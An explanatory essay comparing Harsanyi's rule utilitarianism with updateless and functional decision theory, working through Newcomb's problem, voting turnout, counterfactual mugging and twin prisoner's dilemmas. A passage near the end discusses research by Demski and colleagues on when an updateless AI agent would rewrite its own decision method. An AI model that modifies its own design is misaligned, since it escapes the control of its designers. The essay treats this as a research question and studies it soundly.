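# Rule consequentialism and policy selection in updateless and functional decision theory

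## How Harsanyi's rule utilitarian chooses a strategy

Act consequentialism is the view that an act is right if its expected consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. Rule consequentialism is the view that an act is right if it conforms to the rules whose general adoption would have the best expected consequences. Rule utilitarianism is the form of rule consequentialism that counts only welfare as good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), the first rule consequentialist was arguably George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that the public good should guide the framing of rules but not the ordinary acts that fall under them.

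Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. Both are theories of rational choice that judge an act by the policy or decision procedure behind it. A policy is a function that assigns an action to every situation the agent might face. For example, the act of taking an umbrella this morning might follow from a policy of taking one whenever the forecast is for rain.

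All these theories handle uncertainty through expected utility, the average of an option's possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Eggleston (2017), in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of a doctor choosing between two antibiotics. The conventional one is certain to partly eradicate a disease (utility 2). The experimental one has a 30 per cent chance of eradicating it completely (utility 5) and a 70 per cent chance of doing nothing (utility 1). The experimental antibiotic is the better choice because its expected utility is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2, which is higher than 2.

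Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities belong in that sum. Their standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A very reliable predictor has set out two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both |
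|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has $11,000, so an EDT agent takes one. Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The predictor has already either filled the box or left it empty, and taking both yields $1,000 more in either case, so a CDT agent takes both. The dispute is over whether good things that accompany an act, but are not caused by it, should count in its favour. A utilitarian among other utilitarians faces the same issue whenever the others are likely to reason their way to the same answer.

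### One quantity, two sets of constraints

The economist John Harsanyi modelled that situation mathematically. The philosophers Richard Brandt and David Lyons had tried to show that act and rule utilitarianism are equivalent. In *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, Harsanyi (1977) built a model to test this claim and concluded that it was false. His essay "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), gives a shorter version of the model.

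Both kinds of utilitarian in the model maximise social utility, which Harsanyi defines as the average of everyone's individual utilities. Weymark (2013), in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, explains that a person who expected an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's tastes and circumstances, would rank outcomes by this average if they obeyed expected utility theory. Harsanyi counts the preferences people would have if they were well informed and reasoned carefully, but leaves out those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

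The utilitarians choose a strategy, Harsanyi's word for a policy. It assigns an action to every possible situation, and must assign the same action to any two situations that an agent lacks the information to tell apart.

Suppose now that a society contains *n* utilitarians and some number of other people. Let *W* be social utility and let *b* stand for the strategies of all the non-utilitarians, who may follow traditional morality or plain self-interest. An act utilitarian forms an expectation about the strategies *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ of the other utilitarians, treats them as fixed, and solves:

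choose *s* to maximise *W*(*s*, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ; *b*).

A rule utilitarian also treats *b* as fixed, but lets the strategies of all the rule utilitarians vary together and requires them to be identical:

choose *s* to maximise *W*(*s*, *s*, …, *s*; *b*).

Although largely sceptical of Harsanyi's conclusions, Sowden's doctoral thesis, *The Theory of Rational Decision and the Foundations of Ethics* (1983), grants that the two problems are distinct and can have different solutions. The options also differ in kind. In a note to a later paper, *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* (1985), Harsanyi observes that the act utilitarian compares individual acts, while the rule utilitarian compares moral rules and, on closer analysis, whole moral codes.

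The second formula repeats *s* because, by the definition of rule utilitarianism, people who follow the same general moral rules have the same strategy. The formula does not represent any influence of one agent on another, and Harsanyi does not argue that one person's choice is evidence about the rest. He prefers the second problem to the first for a consequentialist reason. In the essay in Sen and Williams, he says that society would clearly be better off under the rule version of utilitarianism.

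### A thousand supporters and eight hundred opponents

The essay's main example is a ballot in which a thousand voters strongly favour a measure and 800 people will almost certainly vote against it. A simple majority decides, and voting is a minor nuisance.

Harsanyi concludes that if the supporters are act utilitarians, most will stay at home and the measure will fail, "possibly with disastrous consequences for their society". A supporter's vote changes the result only if exactly 800 of the other 999 supporters turn out, because it is then the 801st vote, and each supporter knows that this is extremely unlikely.

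If Harsanyi bars mixed strategies, in which a chance device such as a weighted coin picks the action, rule utilitarians in the same position have only two strategies to compare, everybody voting and nobody voting. If everybody votes, the measure passes by 200 votes. Its benefit far outweighs the small nuisance that voting causes each of the thousand voters, so everybody votes.

The proviso about mixed strategies matters because 199 of those thousand votes are superfluous. If every supporter votes with the same probability *p* = 0.8, the expected turnout is 800, one short of what the measure needs, and it fails slightly more often than it passes. At *p* = 0.85, the expected turnout is 850, and the chance of falling short is only about 1 in 80,000. Accepting that risk saves the supporters 150 trips to the polls on average, which is worthwhile unless the measure is worth more than about twelve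 million times the burden of casting one vote. Even then, some probability between 0.85 and 1 is better than having everyone vote for certain, because the measure fails only if at least 200 supporters abstain.

If the measure is worth 200,000 times the cost of a vote, 0.85 is the best common probability, and at that probability any one supporter's chance of casting the deciding vote is about 1 in 200,000. The expected benefit of a vote then equals its cost, so an act utilitarian who expected the others to vote with probability 0.85 would have no reason to do anything different. This pattern is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. But "nobody votes" is a Nash equilibrium too, since a lone vote against 800 achieves nothing. Act utilitarians can sustain the good pattern once they are in it, but their decision rule gives them no reason to expect it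 rather than the bad one. In what Harsanyi calls the coordination effect, the rule utilitarian compares the two patterns directly and picks the better one.

Voters can also share a strategy and still act differently. If the supporters had numbers on a public register, they could all follow the same strategy, "vote if your number is 801 or lower", and waste no votes. Harsanyi's voters cannot do this because nothing in their situations distinguishes them from one another.

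Economists have long used the example in trying to explain why people vote. In *A Theory of Participation in Elections*, Feddersen and Sandroni (2002) complain that Harsanyi never explains the opposition, because if everyone agreed about social welfare, nobody would vote against the measure and one vote in favour would be enough. In Harsanyi's model, the 800 are not utilitarians and their strategies belong to *b*, but the complaint shows how much the duty to vote depends on them. Feddersen and Sandroni's own model has two camps of voters, each ranking rules by its own preferences, and turnout falls to zero as the smaller camp shrinks. In *A Group Rule–Utilitarian Approach to Voter Turnout*, Coate and Conlin (2004) tested a model based on both against data from Texas liquor referenda and found that it fitted well. This is some evidence that people decide whether to vote in roughly this way,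 but it doesn't show whether they should.

### Promises and what everyone can work out

Harsanyi thought coordination was a less important advantage of rule utilitarianism than what he called the expectation and incentive effects. His example of these effects is promise keeping.

An act utilitarian breaks a promise whenever doing so would produce even slightly more social utility than keeping it. Suppose a farmer promises to pay a neighbour for help with the harvest, then sees after the harvest that the money would do a little more good elsewhere. The farmer weighs that gain against the neighbour's disappointment and the small loss of general trust that one breach causes, and doesn't pay if the gain is larger. A neighbour who understands how the farmer decides can foresee this and has little reason to help. When people decide this way, they can't form definite expectations about each other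 (the expectation effect) and are less willing to do useful things in return for promised rewards (the incentive effect).

The rule utilitarian farmer instead asks which rule about promises would maximise social utility. The answer depends on the causal consequences of a general practice of promise breaking and, more importantly in Harsanyi's view, on the "noncausal logical implications" of a rule that permits many easy exceptions. The farmer has to suppose that everyone knows when the rule allows a breach, and then count the promises people would not rely on and the work they would not do. These losses would occur even if no occasion for a breach ever arose, because people would have adjusted to the rule beforehand, so they are not effects of any breach. The farmer uses the same reasoning to decide which exceptions the rule should allow. Releasing people from promises that impose excessive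 hardship may do enough good to outweigh the lost confidence, but releasing them whenever a slightly better use for the money turns up does not.

Harsanyi argues that the farmer may suppose everyone knows the rule because anyone can, in principle, directly compute which rule is optimal. The neighbour needs only the ability to solve the same maximisation problem, not an announcement or a record of the farmer's past conduct. Harsanyi repeated the point in 1985, adding that people would need to know the rules to comply with them under any moral theory, but that under rule utilitarianism the ability to compute the rules is a further reason to assume that people know them.

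Sowden objects to this assumption because a decision maker might have good reason to believe that nobody else has the skill to work out the optimal rule, and that word of the choice will not get out by ordinary means. The expectation and incentive effects then vanish, and the rule utilitarian may break the promise in exactly the cases where the act utilitarian would. Sowden finds it absurd that the duty to keep a promise should depend on other people's ability to work out the optimal rule. This is a good objection to the claim that others can do so "in principle", since real neighbours do not solve Harsanyi's problem and whatever confidence they have in promises comes mostly from experience. Sowden adds that even with universal knowledge, a rule allowing a breach in one case out of 100,000 would hardly disturb anyone's expectations, a point that belongs to the wider objection that rule utilitarianism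 collapses into act utilitarianism. Harsanyi's argument still supports the conditional claim that if others can anticipate how an agent decides, the way of deciding has good and bad effects that are not among the effects of any single act.

Philosophers dispute how large those costs are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Harsanyi, D. H. Hodgson and John Hospers among those who argue that trust would break down in a society of case-by-case calculators, and Peter Singer and David Lewis among those who argue that it would not. According to the same entry, consequentialists almost never recommend case-by-case calculation as a general way of making decisions. Most act consequentialists use their theory as a standard of right and wrong, and advise people to decide by following rules such as "Don't break your promises". Harsanyi's act utilitarian, who recalculates for every decision,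 therefore decides in a way that most of the theory's defenders don't recommend. Act and rule consequentialism still differ when an act consequentialist who follows rules sees clearly that breaking one would do more good, because breaking it is then right by the act standard.

In 1980 Harsanyi described the contrast in terms of games. Act utilitarians play a noncooperative game, each maximising social utility afresh at every move, while rule utilitarians play a cooperative game in which each chooses a complete strategy at the outset. Alger, Dierks and Laslier (2025), in *Does universalization ethics justify participation in large elections?*, quote his description of this choice as "a firm commitment" to a specific moral strategy. The commitment holds even where an action the strategy prescribes would not, by itself, maximise social utility. The farmer pays after the harvest because paying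 is part of the best overall plan, even though the help has already been given and the money would do more good elsewhere.

### Schwarz's arithmetic

The same 1980 paper contains a starker voting case. A thousand voters all favour a measure, but it passes only if all of them vote, and they cannot communicate. Harsanyi wrote that an act utilitarian will vote only if "reasonably sure" that the other 999 will, so the measure is fairly likely to fail. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks Harsanyi got this case wrong.

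Schwarz (2014), in *Consequentialism and voting*, puts numbers to the case. Let each vote cost 1 unit of utility and let the measure be worth 2,000 in total. If the other 999 all vote, one more vote takes the group's total from −999 to 1,000, a gain of 1,999. If any of them stays at home, the extra vote wastes 1 unit. With *q* as the probability that all the others vote, voting is the better act when

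1,999*q* − (1 − *q*) > 0, that is, when *q* > 1/2000.

So an act utilitarian should vote even when it is very unlikely that everyone else will. Schwarz thinks Harsanyi considered only the most probable case, in which the vote makes no difference, and neglected how large the gain would be in the improbable one.

This is right as a correction of Harsanyi's wording, and it also applies to the first ballot, where a small chance of casting the deciding vote may be well worth a minor nuisance. But the threshold is stricter than it looks, because it applies to the chance that 999 people all vote. If they decide independently and are equally likely to vote, that chance exceeds 1/2000 only when each is more than about 99.2 per cent likely to vote. An act utilitarian therefore does have to be very sure that each of the others will vote.

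Schwarz adds that real voters fall ill or forget. If the chance that somebody fails to appear is above one half, a group that always tries to vote does worse on average than a group that abstains. He counts this against rule utilitarians. But Harsanyi ranks rules by expected social utility, so a rule utilitarian who knew the odds would take them into account and stay at home. Act utilitarians, however, may choose badly. If there is only a one in ten chance that everyone gets to the polls, an act utilitarian who expects all the others to try should still vote, because 0.1 × 1,999 − 0.9 × 1 = 199. If all thousand reason like this, the group's expected total is about 0.1 × 2,000 − 1,000 = −800, compared with zero if none of them tried to vote.

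The most telling reply came from a commenter on the post, whom Schwarz addresses as Arif. Suppose the voters are all alike and rational, they all do the calculation, and all of this is common knowledge. Everyone voting is then an equilibrium, and so is no one voting. In a third equilibrium, each votes with a probability *p* that leaves the others exactly indifferent, so *p*⁹⁹⁹ = 1/2000 and *p* ≈ 0.992. On average 992 people go to the trouble of voting, and the measure passes about once in 2,000 attempts. The group's expected total is roughly −991, the lowest for any common probability, compared with 1,000 if all vote and zero if none do. Yet an act utilitarian in that group makes no mistake, because with the others' behaviour fixed, neither voting nor abstaining would raise the expected total. The rule utilitarian chooses the common probability with the highest total, which is *p* = 1.

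Schwarz accepted that the equilibrium exists and said he was tempted to require rational agents to aim at the best equilibrium available. Under that requirement, everyone would vote if everyone knew that all of them were ideal act utilitarians. Arif answered that agents can be rational and concerned for others' welfare without aiming at the best equilibrium. If the voters just happen to start out voting, Harsanyi could say that act utilitarians need luck that rule utilitarians do not. Schwarz's requirement would forbid agents from giving negligible probability to others' aiming at the best outcome, and he conceded that it is "not part of standard decision theory".

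## How updateless and functional decision theory choose a policy

In Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the output of a program. The same program may run in many places, so the agent can choose a pattern of behaviour for several decision-makers at once, which standard decision theory gives it no way to do. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, *S*, and to a string, *X*, that records all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output, *Y*. Dai then asks what would follow if *S*, on input *X*, returned *Y* rather than something else.

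Dai treats each possible world as a program that calls *S* wherever the agent makes a decision. One world may call *S* several times, for instance if it contains copies of the agent. It may also contain some other program that always gives the same output as *S*, such as a perfect simulation of the agent. The choice of *Y* settles what happens at all of these places. The algorithm then works as follows:

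1. *S* starts with a list of world-programs and a utility function over the ways they might run. In the simple case, this amounts to a probability for each program and a utility for each way it could run.
2. *S* receives the input *X*.
3. For each possible output *Y*, *S* estimates how the world-programs would run if it returned *Y* on input *X*. It can't do all the mathematics this involves, so it relies on a subroutine, which Dai calls "mathematical intuition", to supply probabilities.
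4. *S* returns the output with the highest expected utility over all the world-programs together.

After seeing *X*, an ordinary agent performs a Bayesian update by giving probability zero to every world in which *X* does not occur and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. *S* skips this step and keeps its original probabilities.

In most situations this makes no difference. Dai gives the example of an agent drawing balls from an urn that holds five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the colour that appears. If the first ball is red, the agent's next answer affects its score only in the runs that begin with a red ball, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is also red. The best answer is therefore 4/9, the same as with Bayesian updating, although *S* never discarded the runs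 that begin with a white ball.

### Counterfactual mugging

Updating does make a difference when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens in worlds where it observes something else. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov devised in 2009. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. In Dai's version, the agent has $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega predicts what the agent would have done after heads, and gives the agent $10,000 if the prediction is that it would have paid. With a perfect predictor, the agent's final balance is:

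| Response to heads | If heads | If tails | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Suppose the coin has landed heads and Omega asks for the money. An agent that updates looks only at the "If heads" column and refuses. A UDT agent looks at the expected balance and pays, even though it knows it will get nothing back.

The predictor need not be perfect. Dai requires only that paying makes a prediction of payment sufficiently more likely. Paying costs $100 in half of the cases, and each percentage point it adds to the chance of that prediction is worth $100 in the other half, so paying is justified if it raises the chance by more than one percentage point.

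Before the toss, almost anyone would want to be committed to paying. It is much less clear why the agent should still pay afterwards. Harsanyi's farmer also pays when it is too late to gain by it, but the farmer has already had the neighbour's help with the harvest. The agent in counterfactual mugging pays for a benefit it would have received only if the coin had landed tails. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, suggest thinking of UDT as utilitarian welfare maximisation applied to one's possible selves. The self who sees heads gives up a little so that the self who sees tails can gain a lot. That explains the structure of the choice, but it does not give a reason to pay to someone who doubts that merely possible selves have any claim on the actual one.

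UDT agents sometimes use evidence even in problems of this kind. In a variant by Demski and colleagues, the payment is $10, the reward is $100, and the coin has an unknown bias. The agent sees some sample tosses before the real one. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular samples, the best policy is to estimate the bias from them and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the samples the agent might have seen, the best policy is to pay regardless of the samples. The agent should therefore use the samples only if Omega's prediction takes them into account.

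### From the best output to the best function

Dai's 2009 algorithm looks for the best output for the input it has received. Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input separately would produce the best overall function from inputs to outputs. In 2010 Dai found a counterexample and published a correction, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. The original algorithm is now called UDT1 and the corrected one UDT1.1.

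In the counterexample, two copies of an agent have the same preferences, but one receives the input 1 and the other the input 2. Each must return A or B, and they gain only if they return different letters. Copy 1, using UDT1, asks what would follow if *S* returned A on input 1. That depends on what *S* returns on input 2, which the calculation doesn't determine. A and B look equally bad if copy 1 supposes that the other copy will reason its way to the same letter, and equally good if it thinks the other copy is equally likely to return either, so both copies could return A.

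A UDT1.1 agent compares whole functions. There are four of them:

| Function | Copy 1 returns | Copy 2 returns | Do they gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | No |
| AB | A | B | Yes |
| BA | B | A | Yes |
| BB | B | B | No |

AB and BA are tied, so the agent needs a fixed rule for breaking ties, such as alphabetical order. Both copies then select AB before consulting their numbers. Each copy then consults its number and returns the letter that AB assigns to it.

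McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for each version. Let *E* be one way in which all the world-programs could run, and let *U*(*E*) be its utility. *M* is the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition gives to *E*, on the supposition that the agent responds in a certain way. On receiving *X*, a UDT1 agent solves:

choose *Y* to maximise Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) *U*(*E*), summing over every *E*.

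A UDT1.1 agent solves:

choose *f* to maximise Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*), summing over every *E*,

where *f* is a function from inputs to outputs, or in other words a policy. If *f*\* is the best one, the agent returns *f*\*(*X*). The input *X* does not occur in the second sum at all. The agent uses it only to look up its answer.

The move from UDT1 to UDT1.1 resembles the move from judging acts to judging rules. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that must press a red or a green button, then forgets doing so and must press one again. It knows each time whether this is its first or second turn. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If a UDT1 agent treats its other choice as independent and thinks it more than two-thirds likely to be red, it expects more money from pressing red. If it reasons this way on both turns, it gets $5. Harsanyi's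 act utilitarians can likewise settle on a worse outcome, in which nobody votes. A UDT1.1 agent compares pressing green twice with pressing red twice, as a rule utilitarian compares rules, and presses green both times.

But a UDT1 agent already makes a single choice for every copy that has the same input, so UDT1 is not simply the counterpart of act utilitarianism. If the agent couldn't tell its two turns apart, even UDT1 would have it press green both times. If Harsanyi's thousand supporters were exact copies with identical information, UDT1 would be enough to make them vote, since either all of them would vote or none would. They would need UDT1.1 if they were to use numbers on a public register, because a voter who considers only the best response to "I am number 512" may not find the function under which exactly 801 of them vote.

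### What functional decision theory varies

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) also treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results, given everything in the world that depends on that output. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, which holds between two events that would vary together because both depend on the same computation, even if neither causes the other.

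In their illustration, two calculators work out 6288 + 1048. Both display 7336, and would do so even if they were on opposite sides of the universe and had no common history. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, a different display would lead to a different note. Coincidence does not count. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. A good predictor of an agent's choice is like a second calculator, because it works out what the agent's decision function will return.

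The formula for FDT is easiest to understand next to the one for causal decision theory. In both, *P* stands for the agent's probabilities, *x* for its observations and *V* for utility. *G* is a graph showing which things depend on which. The expression "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation and means setting one variable by hand, recalculating whatever depends on it according to *G*, and leaving everything else alone. A CDT agent solves:

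choose *a* to maximise E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*).

An FDT agent solves:

choose *a* to maximise E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)).

The CDT agent sets its physical act, which leaves a prediction of that act unchanged. The FDT agent sets the output of its decision function, so an accurate prediction changes too. The CDT agent uses the observation *x* to rule out worlds, whereas the FDT agent uses it to determine which output to vary, namely the function's output on input *x*.

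The formula therefore varies only the response to one input, as UDT1 does. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in two footnotes that they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy. They leave that version out of the paper's formula and worked examples for ease of exposition, because as far as they can tell it matters only in some problems with several agents. Dai's numbered copies are one such problem.

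One of those examples, mechanical blackmail, shows how an FDT agent handles an observation. A blackmailer has a program that will publish damaging information, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program, which sends the agent a letter, only after predicting that the agent will pay. Once the letter has arrived, agents following CDT or EDT pay, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. An FDT agent also considers how each response to the letter affects whether it is sent. If the agent would pay, the blackmailer sends the letter and the agent loses $1,000. If it would refuse, the letter comes only by mistake. When the chance of a mistake is 0.0009, refusing costs $900 on average, so the agent refuses. It refuses even after receiving the letter, when it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that the information will come out. If the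 chance of a mistake were above 0.001, it would pay.

### The parallel with Harsanyi

Dai's post does not cite Harsanyi. Nor do Yudkowsky and Soares, whose list of forerunners includes Dai, Gary Drescher and the philosopher David Gauthier. The parallel is therefore a reconstruction and not a record of influence. Set out line by line, it looks like this:

| | Harsanyi's rule utilitarian | UDT1.1 | FDT (2017 formula) |
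|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent varies | One strategy *s*, shared by all rule utilitarians | One function *f* from inputs to outputs, in every world-program that depends on it | The output for one input *x*, together with whatever depends on it |
| What the agent holds fixed | The strategies *b* of everyone else | The list of world-programs and their original probabilities | Everything that does not depend on that output, according to *G* |
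| What the agent maximises | Expected social utility | The expected value of its own utility function | The expected value of its own utility function |

The closest match is between Harsanyi's *s* and Dai's *f*. Harsanyi had to stipulate that a strategy treats indistinguishable situations alike, but Dai's *f* does this automatically, because its input *X* contains all the information available to the agent and a function gives one output for each input.

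The theories differ on what varies with the agent's choice and what stays fixed. In Harsanyi's model, this is determined by moral allegiance. In UDT and FDT, it is determined by which events depend on the same computation as the agent's decision, a factual question that the agent can get wrong. The decision of a self-interested voter whose reasoning mirrored the agent's would vary with the agent's choice, while that of a fellow utilitarian who decided by an unrelated process would stay fixed.

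A UDT or FDT agent's utility function may be social utility, but it may equally be selfish. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who can spend $1,000 to vote and will receive $1,000,000 if she and nine others all vote. If all ten follow FDT, she votes, "not out of altruism" but because she recognises that the others will reason as she does.

They add that if the ten have common knowledge that they all follow CDT, none will vote unless already convinced that the other nine will. This overstates the difference in the way Schwarz thought Harsanyi did. A CDT agent gains by voting whenever the chance that all nine others will vote exceeds 1 in 1,000. If the others decide independently, each needs to be only about 46 per cent likely to vote. Still, nobody voting is an equilibrium for CDT agents, and CDT gives them no reason to leave it.

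### Can an agent carry it out?

A literal search over all policies is impossibly large. If an agent makes ten yes-or-no observations and then chooses between two actions, it has 1,024 possible inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, a number with 309 digits. Harsanyi's rule utilitarian has the same difficulty.

A deeper problem is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that already follow from what one knows, such as the result of a long calculation. A function has only one output on a given input, so an agent that asks what would happen if its function returned something else is supposing something as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling a number other than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They also say nobody yet knows how to work out the graph *G* from observation and experiment. Dai's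 mathematical intuition subroutine is a placeholder for a solution to much the same problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. This is only partly reassuring, because a mathematician usually doesn't know whether the conjecture is true. An FDT agent may be almost certain what it will do and must still reason sensibly about doing otherwise.

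*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski 2017) offers a partial method. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent selects a policy using the inductor's rough early beliefs, and the policy dictates how to use the better beliefs that come later. Suppose Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of pi is even. An agent that worked out the digit before choosing a policy would see no possible gain from paying. Demski's agent selects its policy while still ignorant of the digit, so it pays.

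It is hard to decide when the agent should select its policy. If it selects too early, its beliefs are chaotic and the policy may be foolish, but if it waits too long, it already knows the digit. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" and gives no principled way to choose the moment. In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo asked whether an earlier stage of the inductor could be used to determine how to use the later ones. Martín Soto answered that this only moves the problem, because the foolish decisions then come from the earliest stage. Soto seems to be right that any general rule for separating the information an agent should use from the information it should ignore would already rely on some of that information.

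Even an agent that could select a policy might later want to abandon that method. A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem would rewrite itself to take one box if it could. Demski and colleagues ask when updateless agents would keep their own decision method, because a safe AI design is of limited use if the AI has reason to change it.

Demski and colleagues prove that a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, provided that the problem is fair. A problem is fair if utility depends only on what the agent ends up doing, not on how it came to do it. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that produces the same behaviour without it, and in a fair problem the two are equally good. Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying, because a UDT1.1 agent settles everything in one calculation and so has no later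 decisions to trust or distrust.

UDT1 agents make each decision separately, but they can have a good reason to modify themselves. An agent facing the red and green buttons would benefit from becoming a UDT1.1 agent. To prove a similar result for UDT1, Demski and colleagues therefore have to assume that such coordination problems don't arise. In a more realistic version of the proof, the agent knows only that it will decide by UDT1, not what it will decide. This version still assumes there are no coordination problems, and it lets each self-modification change the response to only one observation. It also requires the agent to estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next move in chess will be before knowing what the move is.

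## How one agent's choice can stand for the choices of others

Harsanyi's rule utilitarian varies everyone's strategy at once because his definition of rule utilitarianism requires the strategies to be identical. Anyone who doesn't start from that definition needs another reason to count what others would do when weighing their own choice. The twin prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case in which there might be one. In the version given by Greene and Levinstein (2020), in *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides*, a woman called Aomame and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and Aomame cares only about her own payout:

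| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Aomame cooperates | $5 | $0 |
| Aomame defects | $10 | $1 |

Aomame gets more by defecting whatever her twin does, so a CDT agent defects. But the twin reasons as she does, so they will almost certainly both get $1 if she defects and $5 if she cooperates. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperation is good evidence that her twin cooperates too. An FDT agent cooperates because both players use the same decision procedure, which returns the same choice in both rooms.

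*Notes on can you control the past* points out that cooperation requires only a copy of the algorithm that makes this one decision, not a copy of someone's entire mind, which would even draw the same silly picture. Twins that share only this algorithm should be much easier to find than complete duplicates.

Aomame's dilemma depends on her being selfish. If she wanted to maximise the total paid to both players, she could guarantee $10 by cooperating, whereas defecting would yield $10 at best and $2 at worst. The moral counterpart is a case like Harsanyi's ballot, where contributing requires some sacrifice and a single contribution almost certainly achieves nothing.

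### Means that are not causes

The computer scientist Gary Drescher argues in *Good and Real* (2006) that even selfish players should cooperate. His argument starts from determinism. Clark's 2006 review, also titled *Good and Real*, quotes his account of choice as a mechanical process in which the agent examines what would be the case if it took each action, then selects one according to its preferences. A character in a computer simulation can compare the fruit on its right with the cliff on its left and move right, even though the program fixed that outcome from the start. To choose well, the character needs to know what would be the case if it moved each way. Drescher then argues that an action can be worth taking for the sake of something it does not cause.

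Drescher illustrated this step in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. Suppose the universe is deterministic, and say that a past state of it has property P if the laws of physics lead from that state to Drescher's right hand being up a billion years later. If he wants the universe of a billion years ago to have had P, he only has to raise his hand now. Raising it doesn't change the past or cause anything in it. But it would be a mistake to keep his hand down because the past is fixed, since the past state would then not have had P. The book calls this non-causal link between an action and a desired state of affairs a subjunctive means–end relation.

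Newcomb's problem has the same structure. The predictor works out from the state of the world which choice the agent will make. If the agent takes only the opaque box, the earlier state led to that choice, and the predictor put in the million dollars. Drescher applies this reasoning even when both boxes are transparent. In that version, the predictor puts in the million only if a simulation shows that the agent, on seeing it, would leave the $1,000. Drescher holds that an agent who can see the million should still leave the $1,000, though he admits that this is strongly counterintuitive and that a short talk is not enough to settle the matter. This agent resembles the UDT agent who pays in counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed heads. Drescher also devised a more complicated scenario of that kind, and argued that the agent should decide by the original probabilities of the coin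 toss.

Drescher's prisoner's dilemma pays each player $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the other player gets nothing. Drescher stipulates that both players can find the correct solution and that each knows this about the other. Someone who can add can predict another competent person's answer to a sum by working it out. In the same way, a player who concludes that cooperating is correct can expect the other player to reach the same conclusion. Cooperating is therefore a means to the other's cooperation, and it serves the player's own ends because $99 is better than $1.

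The philosopher David Lewis had already argued, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, that the two problems are the same. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each also receives $1,000,000 if the other does not take theirs. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction. But Lewis thought it rational to take the $1,000. The equivalence shows only that the two problems should have the same answer, and Drescher needs his argument about means and ends to show what that answer is.

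Few real encounters are as symmetrical as a prisoner's dilemma between ideal reasoners, so Drescher extends the argument to cases where an agent helps one person and is helped by another. Suppose a driver decides whether to stop for a stranded stranger, and other drivers face the same decision when this driver is stranded. If they all reason alike, stopping can be a means to being helped, even if the others never learn of it or have already helped. Drescher calls this subjunctive reciprocity, where cooperating can be a means to good treatment from agents who reason the same way, although it does not cause them to provide it.

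Drescher connects the idea with the Golden Rule and with Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. The question "What's in it for me?" is about what an act will cause. Drescher thinks "How would I like it if others treated me that way?" is also about self-interest, but that it covers what would come with the act non-causally as well. The resemblance to Kant is limited, because Kant's imperative is supposed to bind people whatever they want, while Drescher's cooperator is still pursuing personal goals. As Clark notes, Drescher assumes nothing beyond the physical universe and the goal-seeking machines in it.

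### What the argument leaves open

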